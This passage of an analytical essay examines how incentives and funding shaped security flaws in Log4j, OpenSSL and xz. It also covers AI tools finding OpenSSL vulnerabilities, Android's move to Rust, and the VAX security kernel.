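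After Log4Shell became public, Volkan Yazıcı, one of the maintainers, complained on Twitter that people were bashing the team over unpaid work and "a feature we all dislike yet needed to keep due to backward compatibility concerns". Backward compatibility is a particular problem for a library's maintainers because they don't know who uses a function, so they can't warn those people before removing it and learn who needed it from the complaints afterwards. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the Log4j team, like most in its position, doesn't track who uses its software or how.

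But compatibility was also a reason to turn the feature off. The user who complained in 2014 had warned that switching to Log4j 2 from another logging library could break a program, because Log4j 2 would interpret text that the old library had left alone. The team kept the default, which protected people who might be relying on lookups in messages but left the problem in place for people who expected their messages to come out unchanged.

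### Would money have prevented it?

Yazıcı's tweet circulated widely because profitable companies were using Log4j without paying for it. In *log4j*, the programmer David Crawshaw agreed that this was worth discussing but thought the tweet's remark about compatibility mattered more here. He argued that it was unclear whether money would have prevented the flaw, but that the maintainers would gladly have removed the feature long before if they had felt free to.

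A few weeks after the disclosure, Grobmeier also said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that a better-funded team would not necessarily have caught the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded, however, that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have found it, but that the volunteers didn't have the resources for one. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw, but that an extensive audit might have found it. After taking a security course years later, Grobmeier said in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* that such training might have prevented Log4Shell if it had existed five years earlier.

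Both views can be right if the effect of money depends on what it buys. Paying a specialist to review a risky feature might have helped, but paying the same people to write more features probably would not have. The review would have become easier after 2016, when researchers showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. They presented this at Black Hat, a major security conference that Grobmeier hadn't heard of until Log4Shell.

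On the other hand, many companies that used Log4j employed people who follow such conferences, and for years none of them reported the flaw. A paid security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business finally reported it on 24 November 2021, eight years after it was introduced. Crawshaw's claim holds for funding in general, but not for a well-targeted security review.

### Would anyone have missed the feature?

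Crawshaw also considered the purpose of compatibility, which he said he loves. He wants upgrades to take little of his time, problems to appear before his software is in use, and his knowledge of a tool to stay valid for years. By that standard, he argued, removing JNDI lookups would have hurt fewer people than making a busy part of the library 10% slower, which can easily happen in a release unnoticed. He thought users complain about every breakage because they read compatibility promises too literally, and maintainers become defensive and change too little.

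The team's own search supports him. In late November 2021, while the team was preparing the fix, Apache's *Message lookups should be disabled by default* proposed turning off lookups in messages. The team had searched GitHub and Stack Overflow, two sites where programmers publish and discuss code, and found no sign that anyone used the feature. Apache also pointed out that Log4j was spending processor time searching every message in every application for placeholders, so removing the feature would have made almost everyone's programs slightly faster. The search isn't conclusive, because many companies keep their Java code private, and by then the team had a strong reason to hope that nobody needed the feature.

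Some developers did use JNDI lookups in the configuration. The developers of brXM, a web-publishing product, used one to filter log entries by application, which is close to what Ko had wanted in 2013. When version 2.16.0 turned off JNDI by default, they had to write a workaround. They described the problem on OneHippo, their issue tracker, and noted that their lookup had not been a vulnerability.

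Crawshaw therefore seems to be right about lookups in messages but only partly right about JNDI. The team could have removed lookups in messages, which would have closed the main route of attack, and still left Ko and brXM with what they needed. Logback, a rival library by Log4j's founder, already worked much like this. According to *Comments on the log4shell(CVE-2021-44228) vulnerability*, from Logback's sister project SLF4J, Logback could use JNDI from its configuration file but had no lookups in messages. Logback had its own flaw, but an attacker needed permission to change the configuration file before exploiting it. Log4j 1 had no JNDI lookups in messages either.

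Log4j easily passes the known-alternative test, because other libraries did the same job without this feature, and the 2014 ticket proposed a safer default for Log4j itself.

### Cheap complexity

The payoff test gives less support here to blaming commerce. Ko wanted tidier log files, and the maintainers had nothing to sell, but they had other reasons to accept features. Karwasz observed that features bring users as well as security exposure, and that volunteers expect to get the features they want in return for their work. He concluded, among other lessons, that Log4j had bundled too many features and that the team should learn to say no. These pressures resemble Microsoft's wish to please developers, but no revenue depended on them.

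Companies had a financial reason to adopt large libraries like Log4j, though not necessarily a bad one. Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, which takes its title from a phrase of the security expert Thomas Dullien, summarizes the explanation he gave in a 2018 talk. For most of history, a complex device cost more to build than a simple one. In computing, the reverse is often true. Any general-purpose computer can imitate a simpler machine, and factories make general-purpose processors in such numbers that some cost pennies. Buying one and programming it to behave like a simple device is therefore cheaper than designing the simple device.

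The same is true of software. A huge operating system is free, while a small one written for a single purpose would be very expensive. With the huge one, the buyer also gets all the functions she didn't want, and an attacker can use them. Dullien quoted the novelist Robert Heinlein on how silly it would be to attach a bathtub to an electric motor just because a bathtub was available. Dullien said that adding an unneeded feature to software, by contrast, is almost free.

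Suppose a minimal logger would cost a company $20,000 to write and maintain, while a free library costs $1,000 to install. The library's unneeded functions add expected losses of L. If the company bears all of those losses, it should write its own logger only if L is more than $19,000. If it bears a quarter of them, it will do so only if L is more than $76,000. When L is $5,000, both companies choose the library, and even from society's point of view they are right to. Bad incentives change the decision only when L is between $19,000 and $76,000. (All these figures are invented.)

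Unneeded complexity is therefore poor evidence of bad incentives, since it would accumulate even if builders paid for all the harm. But the calculation assumes that companies know L, and many didn't know they were using Log4j because it had arrived inside some other product. The calculation also leaves out the risk created when everyone chooses the same library. A single flaw then exposes all of them at once, which makes the library a better target. No company has much reason to count its own small contribution to that risk, so this part of the problem is an externality after all.

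Cheap complexity also doesn't explain why Log4j in particular had lookups in messages, since Logback was free too. Dullien's account explains why companies use a large library instead of a small logger, but not why they choose one large library over another, or why a library has the defaults it does.

One remedy is to leave out optional functions unless users ask for them. In 2018, three years before Log4Shell, Log4j's maintainers started a new version that does this by putting JNDI and other optional parts in separate modules. According to Karwasz, they completed the split in September 2024, a year after a German government agency began paying three of them. The timing suggests that the funding may have helped them finish the split, even if it would not have helped them catch the original flaw.

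### What removal achieved

In December 2021 the team finally turned off lookups in messages by default, in version 2.15.0. A few days later Goers proposed removing them altogether in *Remove support for Lookups in messages*, and version 2.16.0 did so. Researchers were by then examining the code closely and found further flaws, so it took four releases to fix everything. But strangers could no longer make an updated program carry out placeholders by putting them in a message. Libraries that had never offered the feature were unaffected by Log4Shell, so this change is a better reversal test than Microsoft's 2002 memo.

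Getting the fix to everyone was much harder, because the old code was inside so much other software. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that people had downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and that almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it by mid-December. Organizations first had to find where they had it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. In July 2022 the Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, and no significant ones on critical infrastructure, though it cautioned that nobody was collecting complete data.

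The share of vulnerable downloads has fallen slowly since then. Dark Reading's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022) put it at 41% in February and early March 2022. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) put it at about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Both figures come from Maven Central, the public repository for Java components that Sonatype runs. Downloads are an imperfect measure of exposure, since one automated system may fetch the same file many times, and an old server that nobody updates fetches nothing. But ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites a similar figure for programs in use, with data from the firm Contrast Security showing that 12% of Java applications still used a vulnerable version in late 2024.

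Cheap complexity doesn't explain these remaining cases well, because the safe versions are also free. Sonatype's reasons include components that nobody looks at again once they work, libraries that arrive inside other libraries with no clear owner, and employers who reward programmers for shipping features but not for removing a vulnerable library. Sonatype sells tools for managing such components, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its last reason is the familiar one about incentives. That reason seems to apply better to the companies that left Log4Shell in place than to the volunteers who created it.

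## OpenSSL: paid features and unpaid maintenance

Log4j's maintainers earned nothing from the features they accepted, whereas companies and government agencies sometimes paid OpenSSL's developers to add specific features to the free library. Hardly anyone paid them to check or simplify the existing code.

OpenSSL lets programs encrypt what they send over a network and confirm which machine is at the other end. The project began in 1998, and by 2014 the two leading free web servers, Apache and Nginx, relied on it for HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. So did mail servers, databases and at least 78 of Cisco's products, including office phones. In April 2014 a serious flaw in OpenSSL, called Heartbleed, became public.

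### A missing length check

HTTPS depends on a protocol called TLS, which has an optional feature called the heartbeat. One computer checks that the other is still there by sending a short text and stating its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL's code didn't compare the stated length with the text that had actually arrived. A computer could send four letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and get back its four letters followed by nearly 60,000 characters of whatever came next in the other machine's memory. That might include passwords, or the private key with which a website proves its identity. The repair was a single check on the length. (A memory-safe language would have blocked the read even without it.)

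*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) estimated that 24–55% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. Netcraft (2014), which surveyed a different population of sites, found heartbeats switched on at only 17.5%. Durumeric and colleagues also examined recorded traffic from four networks. They found no attacks before the flaw became public, but saw the first scans for vulnerable machines within 22 hours afterwards.

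Most of these sites had no use for heartbeats. The feature was meant for a variant of TLS that runs without TCP. Ordinary HTTPS uses TCP, which can keep a connection going without heartbeats. OpenSSL nevertheless had them on by default, and administrators had to rebuild the library to turn them off. Other libraries, including GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, either rejected the malformed requests or didn't support heartbeats at all, so Heartbleed passes the known-alternative test about as easily as Log4Shell.

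The heartbeat code does worse on the payoff test, because nobody appears to have paid OpenSSL to include it. It came from Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student who had helped write the specification. Money had more influence on what happened to code after it reached the project.

### What customers paid for

Millman's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* describes an essay that Steve Marquess, then president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, published about a week after Heartbleed was disclosed. The foundation, which raised money for OpenSSL, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year from all sources. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL without another job. After Heartbleed made the news, about 200 people donated a total of about $9,000 in a week, mostly in gifts of $5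 or $10. At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, $9,000 would pay for 36 hours of work on several hundred thousand lines of code.

Most of the income came from contracts, which Marquess sorted into four types.

| Type of contract | What the customer bought | Effect on the shared library, according to Marquess |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Help with problems, for an annual fee | The most useful type, since the team would usually fix these problems anyway |
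| Features | A new protocol version, or more speed on certain hardware | Usually good for other users too |
| Government validation | A certificate that American agencies require | Useful to far fewer people, and arguably harmful to the code |
| Private consulting | Adaptation to the customer's own systems | Little general interest |

With very few exceptions, he wrote, the contracts specified a deliverable and did not fund code review, restructuring or security work.

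The validation work is the clearest case of money making the code worse. Under the FIPS 140 standard, the American government tests cryptographic software before its agencies may rely on it. Defense Department agencies had helped pay for OpenSSL's validations for a decade. Marquess, who had organized much of that work, said the validations mostly distorted existing code to meet "peculiar and arbitrary requirements" and did nothing for its overall quality. Germany's later payments to Log4j's maintainers were closer to what OpenSSL needed.

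Even a useful feature adds upkeep that its buyer doesn't pay for. Suppose a library has 500,000 lines, each thousand lines needs four hours of upkeep a year, and its one developer works 2,000 hours a year, which is just enough to maintain it. A customer then pays him $125,000 for a feature that takes 500 hours and adds 10,000 lines. That year he has only 1,500 hours left for upkeep, and every year afterward the new lines need another 40 hours, worth $10,000 at his rate, that nobody has paid for. If he takes a similar contract every year, after five years the code needs 2,200 hours of upkeep a year and gets 1,500. (All these figures except the $250 hourly rate are invented.) He could protect the code by refusing the contracts, but then he would have no income.

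Developer time was even scarcer than money. The foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts waiting because no qualified developer was free. Some clients asked whether paying more would help, and Marquess sometimes had to tell them it wouldn't. An extra contract in 2014 would therefore have lengthened the queue or taken Henson away from maintenance.

Poul-Henning Kamp, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, described how a lack of money also makes code complicated by leaving old code in place. In *Quality Software Costs Money* (2014), he complained that OpenSSL still supported VMS and 16-bit Windows, which were already obsolete. Removing such code means finding out who still uses it and testing what is left, and customers rarely pay for that. Paid work made OpenSSL more complex, and its developers had too few unpaid hours to remove the old code.

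### Why the users didn't pay

Marquess wanted at least six full-time developers. At 2,000 hours a year each and $250 an hour, six would cost $3 million a year, or $3,000 for each company in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms. He accused companies on that list of selling products that contained OpenSSL and asking the team for free advice while contributing nothing.

Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose that each of those 1,000 companies loses $20,000 a year to flaws in the library, and that the six developers would halve the losses. Each company would pay $3,000 and save $10,000. But a company that refuses to pay still saves $10,000 if the others go ahead, and a company that pays the whole bill alone loses almost $3 million. So every company waits for the others, although all of them would gain if they all paid. The library's licence makes waiting easy because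 it lets anyone use the code without paying. This is an externality, like the hijacked home computers in Anderson's account, except that the decision not to pay withholds a benefit from other people instead of imposing a harm.

Kamp's experience contradicted the simple version of this model, which predicts that the company with the most to lose will be the most likely to pay. He lived partly on contributions from users of Varnish, a free program that speeds up websites. All but one of the big corporations that depended on it gave nothing, while a number of smaller firms kept it going. He thought the head of a small firm was more likely to know which free software it used, and that in a large firm a request for money got lost before it reached anyone who could approve it.

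This differs from free-riding, because a company can't deliberately leave others to pay if nobody in charge knows that money is needed. It is probably also easier to solve. Kamp's advice was to have the developer send an ordinary invoice, which a manager could file under software licences. He reckoned that a dozen medium-sized companies paying $500 a month each, or $72,000 a year in all, would greatly help any such project.

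### Whether money would have found the flaw

Marquess wanted more funding, but his essay gives good evidence that funding alone wouldn't have been enough. The developer who wrote the heartbeat code knew the specification as well as anyone, and the OpenSSL team reviewed his work before accepting it. Multinational companies and government agencies with huge resources used the library, and academics who would have been glad to find such a bug had studied it closely. The bug still went unreported for two years. Marquess was more surprised that this hadn't happened more often.

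Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have uncovered the flaw, but Henson, the project's only full-time developer, had reviewed the code and missed it. More money might have paid for a second reviewer with fewer other duties. The timing of the discovery also suggests that few people had looked closely. Nobody reported the flaw for two years, and then two groups found it independently within two weeks, Neel Mehta at Google on 21 March 2014 and the Finnish firm Codenomicon on 2 April. So it can't have been very hard to see for someone testing that part of the code.

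Marquess's list is strong evidence that wealthy users don't automatically check the free code they depend on. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if somebody had paid people to check it, which the industry tried next.

### Paying for maintenance

On 24 April 2014, just over two weeks after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which technology companies would jointly pay for important free software. Its members included Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon, which each promised $300,000 over three years. A joint fund is a standard way to address free-riding, because each company can see that its rivals are paying too.

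In early 2015 the Linux Foundation reported that the fund was paying Henson and Andy Polyakov to work on OpenSSL, had arranged the team's first meeting in 15 years, and had begun an outside audit of nearly half a million lines of code. It also supported projects that hadn't had a similar disaster, such as the software that synchronizes computers' clocks.

The effect on OpenSSL was large. Paul Kehrer and Alex Gaynor maintain a Python cryptography library that has depended on OpenSSL for twelve years. In *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (2026), they described OpenSSL before Heartbleed as languishing. Afterwards it adopted a proper review process, began testing every change automatically, and started fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to see what breaks.

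Some of the new effort went into removing features. Version 1.1.0, in 2016, dropped an obsolete version of the protocol and the support for FIPS validation, and version 1.1.1, in 2018, dropped heartbeats. Unlike testing, removing a feature leaves less code to search for bugs. For these few years at least, the money seems to have reduced both the backlog and the difficulty of securing OpenSSL.

Funding kept growing, and by 2024 the project had fourteen employees and an income of about $5.5 million. Two organizations now support it. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024) thanked sponsors including Bloomberg, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz, and thanked Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, for paying for an audit. The OpenSSL Corporation ended 2025 with 21 staff and earned all its revenue from commercial support contracts, the type that Marquess had considered most useful to everyone.

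Paid staff now do most of OpenSSL's code review. According to the project's statistics, its employees did 71.8% of the reviews in 2025. Individual volunteers did only 2.2%, although they made 20.6% of the commits (the separate updates that developers add to the code).

### What the funded project built

OpenSSL 3, released in September 2021, made the library more complicated again. Kehrer and Gaynor wrote that it was slower and harder to use than the previous version, and that its testing had not improved enough. In one comparison, a basic operation in a new encryption method took 37 lines of code with OpenSSL and 19 with BoringSSL, a version of the library that Google split off in 2014.

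They traced much of the trouble to a design called providers, which lets outsiders supply their own implementation of an algorithm. Because a program could replace any algorithm while it was running, nearly every operation needed extra precautions, such as locks to keep one part of the program from interfering with another. These slowed the library down. The developers added caches, and then intricate memory management that introduced bugs, but the library was still slower than before. Feisty Duck's *OpenSSL Performance Still Under Scrutiny* describes similar findings from the developers of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. They advised people who cared about performance to avoid version 3.

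Kehrer and Gaynor concluded that the problems don't come from underfunding, the usual explanation. The two organizations employ more software engineers than work full-time on BoringSSL or on LibreSSL, another version of OpenSSL, which the OpenBSD project split off after Heartbleed.

It is less clear what did motivate the design, and Kehrer and Gaynor admitted that they often couldn't work it out. FIPS validation is an obvious possibility. The companies SafeLogic and Oracle began backing an effort to restore it in 2016 and 2017 respectively, and version 3 delivered the validated code as a provider. The validated code and the flexible design arrived together, but that doesn't show that paying customers were the reason the whole library became so flexible. Google had its own module validated without such a design.

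None of OpenSSL's forks made the same choices, which Kehrer and Gaynor took as a sign that the complexity wasn't necessary. But the forks don't serve quite the same users. BoringSSL exists mainly for Google's own products and doesn't promise outsiders a stable interface, whereas OpenSSL has customers with all sorts of systems who expect their programs to keep working. Some of the extra complexity probably comes from serving them. The ability to replace a standard algorithm while a program is running is harder to justify that way, and looks like produced difficulty.

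Kehrer and Gaynor are now looking into moving their library to one of the alternatives. They don't plan to rush, because the change would affect their users, especially those who redistribute the library.

### An exhausted maintainer

Many shared components never got funding like OpenSSL's. One of them was xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, which Lasse Collin had maintained for years, largely alone. In 2022 people on its mailing list complained about his slow progress and urged him to bring in someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever controlled it into many Linux servers. Andres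 Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, and in March he discovered the backdoor before most systems had received it.

Heartbleed was an accident that an overworked reviewer missed, but the xz attacker exploited overwork by offering Collin the help he needed. The attack did not depend on any property of the compression code, so simplifying xz would not have prevented it, though a smaller project would have been less of a burden. A second paid maintainer might well have prevented it, since Collin would have had less reason to rely on a stranger.

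### When finding bugs becomes cheap

Since 2025, AI systems have been finding flaws in OpenSSL faster than people used to. AISLE, a company that sells an AI security tool, claims credit for all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. That is broadly right, though OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits at least one of them jointly to a researcher from outside AISLE. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's claim to 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities that received a 2025 CVE number. In April, Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, credited AISLE with five of another seven. OpenSSL rated most of these flaws low in severity, though one announced in January could have let an attacker run code remotely under certain conditions.

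When maintainers receive a report, they have to confirm the flaw, judge its severity, repair it in every version they still support and coordinate the release. Good reports shorten this work a little. OpenSSL adopted AISLE's fixes for ten of the twenty flaws AISLE found, and Tomáš Mráz, the foundation's chief technical officer, praised the quality of AISLE's reports in a statement published in AISLE (2026). But other researchers, including Gaynor, who now works at Anthropic, also reported at least three of AISLE's five April flaws to OpenSSL, so the maintainers had to read duplicate reports.

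Other projects have fared worse. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after receiving a flood of worthless ones written by AI. A maintainer may need hours to disprove a plausible report that an AI system can produce in minutes.

AI companies have a commercial reason to search OpenSSL for bugs without charging. AISLE's accounts of its discoveries end by offering the same system for sale, and finding a flaw in famous code is good advertising. OpenSSL lists the company as a supporter that contributes work instead of money, and its maintainers can run AISLE's tool on proposed changes before accepting them. This partly solves the free-rider problem for finding bugs. It helps less with repairs, and even less with obscure libraries, because finding a flaw in little-known code attracts few customers.

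### Old flaws and new ones

The ages of the January flaws help to separate the backlog from the difficulty. According to Fort, three of the twelve dated from 1998–2000. They remained in the code through Heartbleed, the audits that followed and a decade of paid maintenance, so they belong to the backlog. An AI system that clears this backlog is doing something that paid human reviewers hadn't done.

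At least four of the others were in features added since late 2023, such as QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Much of that work was hard to avoid, because a cryptography library that doesn't support new standards gradually becomes useless. But even with a staff of reviewers and far better tests than in 2014, the project was releasing new flaws while it fixed old ones.

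OpenSSL's automated tests are a smaller example of the same problem. They caught a serious memory error in version 3.0.4, but only when they happened to run on a certain kind of processor. According to Kehrer and Gaynor, the developers were so used to tests failing at random that they apparently dismissed the result and released the version with the bug. Later funding had paid for the test that could find the bug, but the library had become so complicated that people no longer trusted its tests.

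The best available comparison is with BoringSSL and LibreSSL, which split off from OpenSSL in 2014 with nearly the same code and the same backlog. Kehrer and Gaynor, who use these libraries every day, found both easier to read than OpenSSL, and credited OpenSSL's offshoots with progress on testing and verification over the years in which OpenSSL fell behind. This is a judgement about complexity, not a count of flaws. Comparing flaw counts would require searching all the libraries equally hard, and AISLE's totals cover only OpenSSL.

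## Android's Rust code and the VAX security kernel: two attempts to build differently

OpenSSL and its simpler offshoots are written mostly in C, which lets a program read or write memory it should never touch. A more radical remedy than simplifying the code is to change the language, as Google did when it wrote new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. The results are some of the best evidence on whether a technical problem gets easier when builders change an early choice. In the 1980s Digital Equipment, then one of the largest American computer makers, tried to build a secure core for its VAX computers, but it gave up in 1990.

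### How Rust rules out memory errors

A running program constantly reserves pieces of memory, uses them and releases them. In C, and to a large extent in C++, the programmer has to keep track of this herself. If her code reads or writes past the end of a piece, it has an error like Heartbleed. If it keeps using a piece after releasing it, that memory may already have been assigned to another part of the program, and an attacker who controls what that part stores there can sometimes take over. Releasing the same piece twice can damage the records of which memory is free. A C compiler will usually compile code that contains any of these mistakes.

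Rust's compiler enforces an ownership rule. Each piece of memory normally has one owner, and the program frees it automatically when the owner is finished with it, so a programmer can't free it twice. Other parts of the program may borrow the memory, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower could outlast the owner or one part could change the data while another is still reading it.

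Suppose one function permanently hands a customer's record to a second function, then tries to print the customer's name. In C this compiles, and it may work for years until somebody changes the second function to free the record. In Rust it doesn't compile, because the first function no longer owns the record. The compiler can't check everything in advance, since the length of an incoming message is unknown until it arrives. Rust therefore checks lengths while the program runs, and stops the program if it tries to read past the end of the message.

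Some code, such as code that controls hardware or calls an old C library, has to do things the compiler can't verify. Rust allows this only inside blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

### What changed in Android

The Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was 24%, according to Google, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that it had fallen below 20% for the first time. The industry norm is about 70%. The number of memory errors in Android also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share didn't shrink just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

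Vander Stoep also compared flaws per line. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. The Rust flaw was a write past the end of a piece of memory in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and the team fixed it before any public release. An attacker couldn't have exploited it on phones with Android's default memory allocator, which surrounds large pieces of memory with forbidden zones that crash the program if it tries to access them.

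The estimate is based on only one flaw, which makes it imprecise, but this is not its main problem. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

Time is a somewhat bigger problem, because people have had decades to find flaws in old C code and only a few years to find them in Android's Rust. But even if only one in 50 memory flaws in the Rust code has been found, the true density would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the historical figure.

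Differences in what the code does are harder to correct for. Code that decodes videos from strangers gives attackers more opportunities than code that draws a settings menu, and Vander Stoep didn't specify which C and C++ code the historical figure came from. He also didn't say whether that figure included flaws the team caught before release, as the Rust figure does. The direction of the result is hard to doubt, but there is no reason to expect a thousandfold ratio elsewhere.

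Android's Rust code includes about 200,000 lines in unsafe blocks. At the historical rate for C and C++, those lines would have contained about 200 memory flaws, but the team has found one in all of its Rust. Vander Stoep suggested several possible reasons, including that an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers look at it more carefully.

Google's figures on everyday development allow a fairer comparison, because they cover Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made in the same years by overlapping groups of its own developers. Among medium and large changes, the team withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. But nobody assigned the languages at random. A C++ change is probably more likely to alter old, tangled code, while a Rust change is more likely to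 add to recent code, which could explain part of the gap.

If Rust is faster to work in as well as safer, companies had a selfish reason to adopt it sooner. Part of the reason they didn't is that they had to invest in it before they saw the benefits. Google had to train people and build tools that let Rust and C++ code call each other, and it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to help with the tools. Rust's advantage in review time grew sharply only between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributed to the team's growing experience with the language.

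### Why old code isn't always the worst

Most of Android was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and Google had no plan to rewrite all of it. Google says the number of flaws fell anyway because people gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, and code that nobody changes doesn't acquire new ones. If flaws decay at a constant rate and last λ years on average, a fraction e^(−t/λ) remains after t years.

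Google calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The higher figure is based on vulnerability lifetimes observed in Android and the Chromium browser, and corresponds to an average lifetime of 2.5 years. The lower figure is based on a 2022 study of free and open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and corresponds to an average of about 4.1 years. If new C code starts with 1,000 flaws per million lines, the formula gives the following densities.

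| Age of the code | Flaws left if they last 2.5 years on average | Flaws left if they last 4.1 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 450 | 610 |
| 5 years | 140 | 290 |
| 10 years | 18 | 87 |

A team that can write a million lines of Rust therefore does better to use them for new code than to replace a million lines of five-year-old C. Writing the new code in Rust avoids up to 1,000 flaws, while rewriting the old code removes between 140 and 290 and may introduce new mistakes of other kinds.

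The same reasoning explains how the total number of flaws can fall without anyone rewriting the old code. If programmers add 100 memory flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, the total settles at 250. If they then switch most new work to Rust and add only 20 a year, the total drops to about 77 after five years and eventually to 50. Google ran a more detailed simulation in which the codebase doubled every six years and the switch to safe languages took ten years. The number of flaws still fell while the amount of unsafe code was growing.

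However, a constant rate of decay is probably too optimistic for very old code. Three of the OpenSSL flaws announced in January 2026 dated from 1998–2000. If flaws last 4.1 years on average, only about one in 600 should survive for 26 years. OpenSSL would then have had to start with roughly 1,700 flaws for three to remain, or about 100,000 if the average is 2.5 years. More likely, some flaws are much harder to find than others, as the IBM mainframe studies suggested. The measured lifetimes also exclude flaws that nobody has found.

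Google's advice to leave most old code alone is therefore sound as long as attackers keep finding flaws at about the same rate as in the past. It is less sound if AI tools like AISLE's can quickly find flaws that people missed for decades, because attackers can use such tools too.

### Was C a choice before Rust?

Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015, seven years after the first Android phone went on sale, so Android's original developers could not have chosen it. They did use another memory-safe language, Java, for most applications. Java runs a garbage collector, which periodically finds and frees memory the program can no longer reach, so the program can't use memory after it has been freed. Garbage collection takes processor time and memory, and programmers have less control over when it happens. Vander Stoep described Java and its relative Kotlin as complementing Android's lower-level languages,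 not as interchangeable with them.

Microsoft's research system Singularity had gone much further. It relied on a language's own checks to keep programs apart, while ordinary systems rely on the processor's memory hardware. According to MIT's lecture notes *Language/OS Co-Design / Singularity* (2012), Singularity's designers turned the hardware protection off, so in principle every instruction could reach all of the machine's memory. Singularity showed that an operating system could be built largely on language safety, but it wasn't compatible with Unix, so the many existing Unix programs would not have run on it.

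The known-alternative test therefore gives different results for different programs. Before 2015, no practical language combined memory safety with the control that device drivers and fast video decoders got from C, so most of the difficulty of securing them was intrinsic. Even then, choosing C or C++ for a program that would have run well enough in Java made it harder to secure.

The definition of intrinsic difficulty also takes the knowledge of the time as given, although that knowledge depends partly on what people will pay for. Much of Rust's early development happened at Mozilla, a browser maker that had to defend millions of lines of C++. If vendors had been liable for memory errors in the 1990s, something like Rust might have arrived earlier. Nobody can test that, but the possibility makes the boundary between the two kinds of difficulty less firm than the definitions suggest.

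The boundary has moved gradually since 2015, because a language also needs libraries, tools and people who know it. Android's first kernel with Rust support enabled, and its first production driver in Rust, came a decade after Rust 1.0. The risk of memory errors is now hard to describe as unavoidable for most new low-level code at a company like Google, though it may still be unavoidable for a small firm whose chip supplier provides only C tools.

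### A secure kernel without enough buyers

Rust removes one class of mistake from programs of any size. An older approach was to make the trusted core small enough for experts to check all of it. Anderson's calculation showed that this can give the defender the advantage. American military planners had wanted such a core since the early 1970s, when they needed computers that could hold secret files while people without clearance used the same machine.

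The Air Force asked a panel led by Jim Anderson (not the Cambridge engineer) and Ted Glaser for a solution. In 1972 the panel proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). It would check every access to information, protect itself from tampering, and be simple enough to analyse and test completely. A security kernel is a small piece of software that does this job. The panel estimated that the lack of such systems was costing $100 million a year.

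The first attempt to build a full version was a government project to restructure Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a basic goal. The project ended in 1976 when it lost its funding. Some senior Air Force executives had opposed it because they believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

The Defense Department then decided to rely on industry, and set up the Orange Book scheme to evaluate vendors' products. The book, published in 1983, ranked systems in classes. C2 required ordinary access controls, B1 added security labels such as Secret and Top Secret, and the top class, A1, required a formally verified design. Its drafters called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels", and expected vendors to enter at C2 and move up as demand grew.

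Digital aimed for the top of this scale with VAX/SVS. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes it as a virtual machine monitor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones and keeps them apart. This design avoided the compatibility problem that later troubled Microsoft, because customers could keep running Digital's ordinary operating systems inside the virtual machines. Only the monitor underneath had to be trusted.

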